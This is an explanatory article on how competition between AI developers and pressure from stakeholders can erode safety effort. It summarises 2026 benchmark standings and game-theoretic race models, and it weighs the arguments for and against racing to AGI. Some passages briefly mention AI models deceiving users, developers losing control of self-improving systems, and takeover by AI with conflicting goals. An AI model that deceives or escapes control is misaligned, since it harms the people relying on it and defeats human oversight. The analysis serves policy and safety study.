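# How competition and stakeholder pressure can make the development of AGI less safe

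## What is meant by a race to AGI, and who takes part in it?

A race to AGI is a competition between companies and between states to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers, and some heads of the competing companies, worry that this competition makes AGI development more dangerous. A developer that stops to test its systems, or to find out how to control them, may fall behind one that does not. Developers also answer to investors, customers, staff and governments, who have their own reasons to want development to go faster or slower.

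### The basic terms

There is no agreed definition of AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor chose their own. The editors found that most of these definitions describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at human level or better, with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI more strictly, as a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system that could replace average accountants, programmers and other office professionals might meet only the looser definition. Competitors can therefore disagree about what counts as reaching AGI, and a few people already hold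 that somebody has reached it. Rendall and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond AGI, which they think might follow soon after it.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The term does not include companies that only use such systems, such as a large bank that runs its customer service on OpenAI's models.

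Safety effort means the time, money, computing power or speed that a developer gives up to lower the chance that a system causes serious harm. The clearest example is extra weeks of testing before a release. Safety effort also includes sales that a developer gives up by limiting who can use a system. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI restricted the model to security customers it had approved.

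In models of AGI races, a catastrophe is a disaster that ruins the outcome for every competitor, whoever caused it. Losing control of a system that had learned to improve itself rapidly could be a catastrophe in this sense, since it might leave nobody alive. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would not qualify, because it harms its users and its maker while the maker's rivals carry on.

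An externality is a harm that one party's action causes to others and that the party therefore leaves out of its own calculation, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Suppose that a developer skips a month of testing, which raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The developer weighs the month it gains against a slightly higher chance of losing its own business. It does not count the same added risk to its rival and everybody else alive.

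A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. For example, suppose two developers can each test a new system for either six months or three. If both choose six, they split the market evenly. If only one chooses three, it releases first and takes most of the market. As long as each values the extra sales more than it minds the extra danger, each will test for three months whatever the other does. They then still split the market evenly, but with less safe products, and neither gains by going back to six months on its own. "Equilibrium" here means only that the situation is stable, not that it is good.

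### Neither an ordinary market nor an arms race

People use "race" loosely in this field. The papers in the RAND collection share no single meaning of the word, as its editors note, and they point to an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. For questions of safety, it is more useful to define a race narrowly, as a competition in which being first is worth more than being equally good but later. Two laboratories seeking the same patent are racing in this sense, but two bakeries on the same street are only competing, because the second to perfect a loaf can still sell it. Where AGI falls between these cases is disputed. A company that arrived second with an equally good system could presumably sell it, but some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that the first to reach superintelligence could take over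 the world.

A race to AGI also differs from an ordinary market in who bears the losses from carelessness. A carmaker that skimps on brakes loses customers to its rivals, whereas an AGI catastrophe would hurt the rivals too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an economic model of two competing firms. As in older work on patent races, each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The model adds a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. This rate depends on how far the leading firm has taken the technology, and after a disaster both firms earn nothing. The main question is then how far the two firms will go before they stop.

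In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps going regardless of what the other does while the risk is small compared with the profit from going further. Once the risk is large, each firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. The model assumes that the danger comes entirely from developing the technology and that a runner-up close behind the leader adds nothing to it. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but each omits part of the danger. For example, people can also do great harm with a finished system.

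A race to AGI also differs from an arms race, in which states build weapons to use against one another or to deter one another from using them. Rendall and colleagues see two familiar dangers of arms races in a race to AGI: a rival may overtake the state that started it, and fear of a shift in power may set off a war. The danger they call new is that humanity loses control of the AI itself. Unlike a warhead, a system more intelligent than its builders might have plans of its own. The participants differ as well, because companies with civilian customers do most of the building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, observe that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with visible plants, while military and civilian AI are often the same in operation. States that wanted to limit only military AI would have to look deep into each other's economic and military secrets.

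### Pressure from rivals and pressure from stakeholders

Two kinds of pressure affect a developer's safety effort. One comes from its rivals. The example of the two test periods shows the simplest form of this pressure, in which the prospect of finishing second is enough to reduce that effort, even if no rival makes a threat.

The other pressure comes from stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in a developer's decisions and some means of affecting them. Investors can withhold money, customers can leave, researchers can resign, directors can dismiss a chief executive, and a government can do most of these things and also pass laws. Stakeholders may press for caution, but they may equally press for speed, and rivalry gives them a reason to. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (October 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as chasing trillion-dollar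 valuations in stock market debuts while "touting their superior capabilities". If investors value a company for its lead, a long delay for testing costs them money because it endangers that lead.

Such pressure often travels along an influence chain, a series of parties in which each can reward or penalise the next. For example, savers want a good return from their pension fund, so its managers press a company's directors for growth. The directors set targets for the chief executive, who decides how many weeks the safety team gets. This can make the product less safe even if none of these people wants that.

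### The competitors in late 2026

The five most prominent American developers of large models are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Their main Chinese rivals are Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM), and DeepSeek. Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance also build large models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, condenses results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 stands at 150. Its data from June 2026 allow a comparison on one scale:

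| Company | Country | Highest-scoring model listed | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
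| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

All of these models now have successors. The margins of error are several points either way, so the order of models with similar scores means little.

The American and Chinese governments are also competitors, although neither has a model in the table. They influence the race through money, rules and access to chips. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The American government also restricts the export of advanced chips to China. China's intentions are less clear, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

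### How close the race is

The lead changes hands often. GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Those figures somewhat exaggerate how fast the lead changed hands, because Epoch AI counts models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months without a break. Epoch AI also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Still, at this pace, a developer that holds back a finished, leading model for two months of extra tests can expect another model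 to have matched or passed it by the time it is released.

The autumn of 2026 followed the same pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in late October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon amounts to roughly seven months of progress at that rate. The gap is wide by recent standards, but it does not appear on every measure. On Arena, a site where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the first three places in the third week of November and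 Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure users' preferences, which may not reflect how powerful or dangerous a system is.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months in the period to October 2025. This method favors open models, because it treats one as having caught up with an earlier leader unless that leader is significantly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for, and because leading companies do not always release their best systems. Mantell and Stewart put the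 lag on cybersecurity alone at six to seven months in October.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between the United States and China looks similar to the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI calculated that every model at the top of the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models followed seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The eight-point difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max in the table corresponds to about the same lag.

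Later estimates differ on whether the Chinese lag is shrinking. The Business Times reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure is based on one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A gap of a few points near the top of a test can hide a large difference in ability. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months, as the United States closed loopholes in chip rental and American companies made it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own.

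The difference in computing power favours the longer estimates of China's lag behind the United States. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues add that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The top American companies are therefore weeks or a few months apart, and the two countries more probably half a year or more.

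### Where the worry came from

The fear that developers would neglect safety in their haste is older than any of these models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over all others, a prospect that makes coming second seem intolerable. Two years later, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a formal model in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. By 2025, Miles Brundage was arguing in the RAND collection that rivalry already led companies to cut corners. In the same volume, however, Sarah Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty about what each side has is the greater threat to peace, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it.

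Heads of frontier developers now voice the worry themselves. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a halt to development if all his rivals halted too. He answered "I think so", in an exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote at the start of their paper. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Answering a question about a hypothetical pause commits neither man to anything, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either would do. Their answers do match the preference that Fudenberg and Koh derive for a high level of risk, which is to stop if and only if the other stops.

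Amodei has since argued, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. If they slow down more than that, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that fear of China no longer matches the measured gap. Many in Washington speak of China as catching up, although its models keep scoring months behind in evaluations. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

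## Why would a developer that fears a catastrophe still cut safety?

A developer may believe that a carelessly built AI could be catastrophic for everyone, including itself, and still gain by being less careful. Its precautions help only if it finishes first. If a hastier rival wins, the developer loses the prize and faces the danger of the rival's system anyway. How much risk developers take for this reason depends on how many of them there are, how much they mind losing and what they know about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal publication 2016) presents the simplest model of the problem, and several later models extend it.

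### A race between equal teams

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents how quickly it could build the AI without precautions. Capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

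The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The other teams' safety levels make no difference, because those teams never finish.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad for it as a catastrophe. No team in the model prefers a catastrophe to a rival's success. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high e, even if it does not hate its rivals.

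The maximum capability μ indicates how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are so close in capability that a slight cut in safety can decide the race. A weak team usually cannot catch a strong one when μ is large, even if it gives up all its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same decision. In the Nash equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider what one team gains and loses if it lowers its safety by a small amount, such as 0.01:

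- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a difference of es. The gain is therefore 0.01 × es/μ.
- If the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, a catastrophe is now 0.01 more likely. The loss is therefore 0.01 × 1/n.

As long as the gain is larger than the loss, every team cuts its safety. Each round of cuts makes success less likely, which makes winning less valuable, until the gain only equals the loss. At that point es/μ = 1/n, and so

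s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − s.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 start at a safety level of 0.9, both will cut safety, because a team that cuts by 0.01 gains 0.009 in expected payoff and loses only 0.005. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent. Each team then has an expected payoff of 0.25. Each would expect 0.5 if both chose complete safety, but either could then raise its own expected payoff by cutting.

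With five teams, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 80 per cent. Extra rivals reduce the harm a team can expect from cutting its own safety, because the team is less likely to win and only the winner's precautions matter. They don't make the cut any more effective at winning the race. Lower enmity (e) makes teams less willing to cut safety, because they gain less by winning. With two teams and an e of 0.5, neither has any reason to cut, and the chance of a catastrophe is zero.

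### Why knowing more can add risk

In this model, teams take more risks when they know their capabilities. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1 if nobody knows any team's capability, so there is no danger.

If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows that it will probably lose. It risks little by cutting its precautions, since they matter only if it wins. These cuts bring the weak teams' scores closer to those of stronger teams, which then have more reason to cut as well. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, and the stronger team wins. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the chance of a catastrophe is 1/3.

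If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of a catastrophe, while a leader that is 1 or more ahead chooses complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of a catastrophe is 5/12.

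The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of a catastrophe for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but public knowledge can be either better or worse than private knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability, the main danger is that a weak team wins. This happens only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When everything is public, the danger arises whenever the two best teams are close in capability, which remains fairly common. More teams can reduce the risk when knowledge is private and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ = 10 and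 e = 1, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

These results depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. In its race between two states, a higher score only improves the chance of winning, and a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race, determines by how much. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

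Luck usually makes the race safer, because it reduces what a state gains by cutting safety. It also affects whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous only if m was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge made the race safer, because states that learned they were far apart competed less.

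Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are refining an existing technology. If AGI developers can predict how much a model will improve with more computing power, their race is probably closer to the decisive kind, in which knowing that a rival is close is dangerous.

Sharing the technology itself has a different effect from revealing how good it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead of the others, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out some research and also reach foreign rivals.

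### Racing for something with a negative value

In the 2013 model, somebody always builds the AI, so the teams cannot compare winning with a world in which nobody builds it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes that comparison. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster but delays the arrival of AGI.

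In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed. Ten firms with a tenth of the industry's chips each, for example, would put more of those chips into speed than two firms with half each. AGI would then arrive sooner and be more likely to end in disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

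Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe is a loss of 150 for every firm, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Reaching AGI is then worth −25 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while others continue can expect −75, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the gain. If its entry adds little to the danger, it does better to join.

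This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI while investing billions in it, as UChicago Harris points out. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up. But they may simply believe that AGI is worth the risk, or that their own company will handle it better than the others.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating investment in AGI as an option that a firm can use whenever it chooses. The model has a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a negative return. Two different models produce this behaviour, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of either. However, both assume that the prize for coming first is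 very valuable.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, firms can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, and the risk of disaster may fall. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm can also reduce the danger by committing to a slower and safer course, because rivals that believe it have less reason to hurry.

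In models like these, a firm goes faster than its industry would want, both because it hopes to win the prize and because of the externality of the added danger. Gan estimates how much each matters in a model of three laboratories advancing from an AI that automates AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of a catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the share of computing power they use for research, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 4 per cent. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, and the externality for the rest. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for only 44 per cent of the difference.

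These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Gan chose the strength of contest that would make laboratories race at the speed in that scenario. The calculation therefore indicates how strong the contest would have to be if the scenario were right, but it does not measure the motives of real companies.

### More than one winner

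In all these models, a single winner gains a large advantage. The AI market has not worked that way so far, since several companies sell AI systems of similar quality and the leader changes often. AGI might be different, but if runners-up could also do well, developers would have less reason to cut safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines an agreement in which each firm promises in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. In the 2013 model, this has the same effect as lower enmity, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. For example, two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's might pledge half the prize to causes that they value 60 per cent as much as their own profits. Their effective enmity would then fall from 1 to 0.625, and the chance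 of a catastrophe would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

The promise is hard to make credible because, as Bova and colleagues note, a firm that won such a prize might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

The other part of the one-winner assumption, that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, may make the race look safer than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk too, as they would if several companies tested or ran powerful systems. Each side's precautions then slow it down as much as before but control only part of the danger, so it takes fewer of them. In the example with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 50 to 75 per cent if both sides' precautions matter equally.

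### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each added bit of safety slows a developer by the same amount, but real precautions vary, and some make a developer more competitive. A chatbot that leaks its users' data loses customers, for example, so fixing the leak helps the company compete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spending on safety in frontier AI is generally hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. But it also argues that developers neglect research on unlikely but catastrophic failures, and it cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The models above are about failures of this kind, which customers give developers little reward for preventing.

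Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow the cost of safety to vary. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. More computing power improves either one, but a more capable system may also be harder to make safe. They call this added burden the "safety tax" and represent it with a number, θ (theta). It can be zero or even negative, for example if customers refuse to buy unsafe self-driving cars.

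Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and that a developer doubles the computing power for both. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 per cent. If θ is 2, they fall by 29 per cent, for example from 4:1 to about 2.8:1, because the system becomes dangerous faster than the precautions improve.

A higher price for computing power can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, a higher price makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with computing power. In the square-root example, α and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. A tax on chips would then reduce the risk if θ were 2 and increase it if θ were 0. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial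 safety tax is more likely, but they note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. Without a good estimate of θ, we cannot tell from the model whether more expensive chips would reduce the risk.

### Waiting, leading and lagging

The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, at the same time, and cannot wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives two states that option. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. Its knowledge may improve while it waits, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, but the other state may act first.

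In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. The reason is risk compensation, which means that people take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. One example has a leader, a laggard and a fairly low enmity of 0.3. The behaviour of the two states depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Above about 20 per cent, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.
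- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits and the leader uses the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful one.
- Below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version immediately.

An improvement that lowered the chance from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 would therefore increase the total risk, though a larger improvement could still reduce it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with autonomous weapons. Major powers have not used fully autonomous ones because they fear horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade them to start while much of the danger remained. If enmity is so high that states already use the riskiest version, safety research simply lowers the risk.

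These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so states that coordinated badly would end up less safe. On the other hand, the states in this model respond only to each side's current level of knowledge, so they cannot reward or punish a rival's earlier behaviour. Models in which rivals observe and respond to each other over time leave more room for restraint.

The teams in the 2013 model also start with equal chances, and the most dangerous situation is a close race between the two best. Stafford and colleagues, however, find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, a laggard can sometimes win with inferior technology, but only by using a version it barely understands. Catching up would let it achieve the same performance at less risk. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie if the laggard is desperate to avoid losing and still has a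 reasonable chance of winning. If it has little chance, it gives up, and the gap is safer. Chinese developers, who seem to be half a year or more behind, would fit the dangerous case only if they or their government dreaded an American victory and believed that a less advanced system could still win.

Because developers differ, helping the most careful one can either reduce or increase the risk of a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do harm if the safety tax is high and the money helps a weaker developer catch up with a stronger one, because both then have more reason to cut safety. Supporting a developer usually reduces the risk if it takes safety much more seriously than its competitors, but often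 increases the risk if it is only somewhat more careful.

A cautious developer's precautions also depend on its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race between a democracy and an autocracy, and assume that the democracy minds a disaster more. The democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than it would against another democracy, because the autocracy's corner-cutting makes it harder for the democracy to win safely.

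## Is it in a competitor's own interest to race?

Some people accept that a race to AGI is dangerous but still want their own side to race. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view in detail to criticise it in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). By their definition, a state or company is racing if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI first. It avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow down its rivals.

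The claim that a competitor should race is about its own interest, not what would be best for the world. It rests mainly on three premises: that the first AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, that the rival will not stop, and that a leader can use its lead to make AGI safer.

### Would the first AGI bring a decisive advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". AGI could do most work, including research, so a country that ran millions of copies would grow richer and invent weapons faster than any other. At the extreme, that country could dominate the world. If the winner were an authoritarian state, everyone else might lose their freedom permanently.

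Whether a lead in AI would let one country overpower another depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a country with the thirtieth generation of some future AI might overpower one with only the fifteenth, but might have little power over one a single generation behind. Current leads are small. A country that fell behind could also train its models on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's models or sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop the most capable state attackers. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three.

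Even a large lead might not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. In the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that a disarming first strike would have to work without having been realistically tested, against an enemy that could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them.

Supporters of racing can reply that AI will soon speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow to many generations before the rival could copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but they point out that developers would be most likely to lose control of their systems during such rapid progress, in which case no country would have the advantage. A country might still gain a large lead this way, but nobody knows how likely it is to do so without losing control.

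Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premise used to justify racing to AGI is a reason not to race. If AGI would let one country dominate the others, and if states put their survival first, then a country that saw its rival about to win would have a strong reason to attack. A race driven by that belief is therefore more likely to end in war. They add that a race would make it harder to keep control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

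The danger of war depends on whether the side losing the race also takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues think that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and that neither the United States nor China would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. They expect the danger to be greatest if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

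### Will the rival stop?

One argument for racing is that if China will build AGI whatever the United States does, American restraint only lets China win. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this argument in October 2025 against a call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The think tank said a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as a typical objection to a moratorium.

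One company's plan does not show that its government is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found no support in China's public statements or visible spending for the claim that China is racing. But public evidence cannot rule out a secret project, and a government that is not racing today could start next year.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried that assuming a rival will race could be self-fulfilling. If the United States races because it expects China to, China has a new reason to race, and its response then seems to confirm the American fear. The two authors argue that no country can be certain its rival will race no matter what, because its own actions affect the rival's. They do not say whether a country should race if it did have that certainty.

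A country that holds back has other ways to protect itself. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each power threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at superintelligence, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might gain time. But they also think the threats would stop working once developers no longer needed huge data centres, and that a missile fired at the wrong building could start a nuclear war.

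### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would make room for safety, because the leader could "cash in" part of it to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. For example, a country eight months ahead could stop for six months at the most dangerous point and still finish first. The 2013 model of Armstrong and his co-authors gives this idea some support. In the model, when every team's capability is public, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

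Another argument is that going fast helps safety research directly. Researchers may learn little about controlling a very capable system by studying a weak one, and capable systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

Racing may not lengthen a competitor's lead. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, both sides reach AGI sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of development, which would leave researchers half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Twice as many researchers could make up for this, but a race draws people and computing power away from safety.

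A leader must also be willing to stop. Much safety research consists of tests for dangers, such as whether a model deceives its users. A developer that finds deception and releases the model anyway has not made it any safer by testing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped, since it has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment.

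Even successful technical work would leave some dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and alignment research directly addresses only one, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to prevent a rival from getting it, a series of shocks that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI by people trying to keep up with competitors. Preventing these would take laws, treaties and new institutions, and a lead of a few months would leave little time to create them.

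### The careful developer's argument

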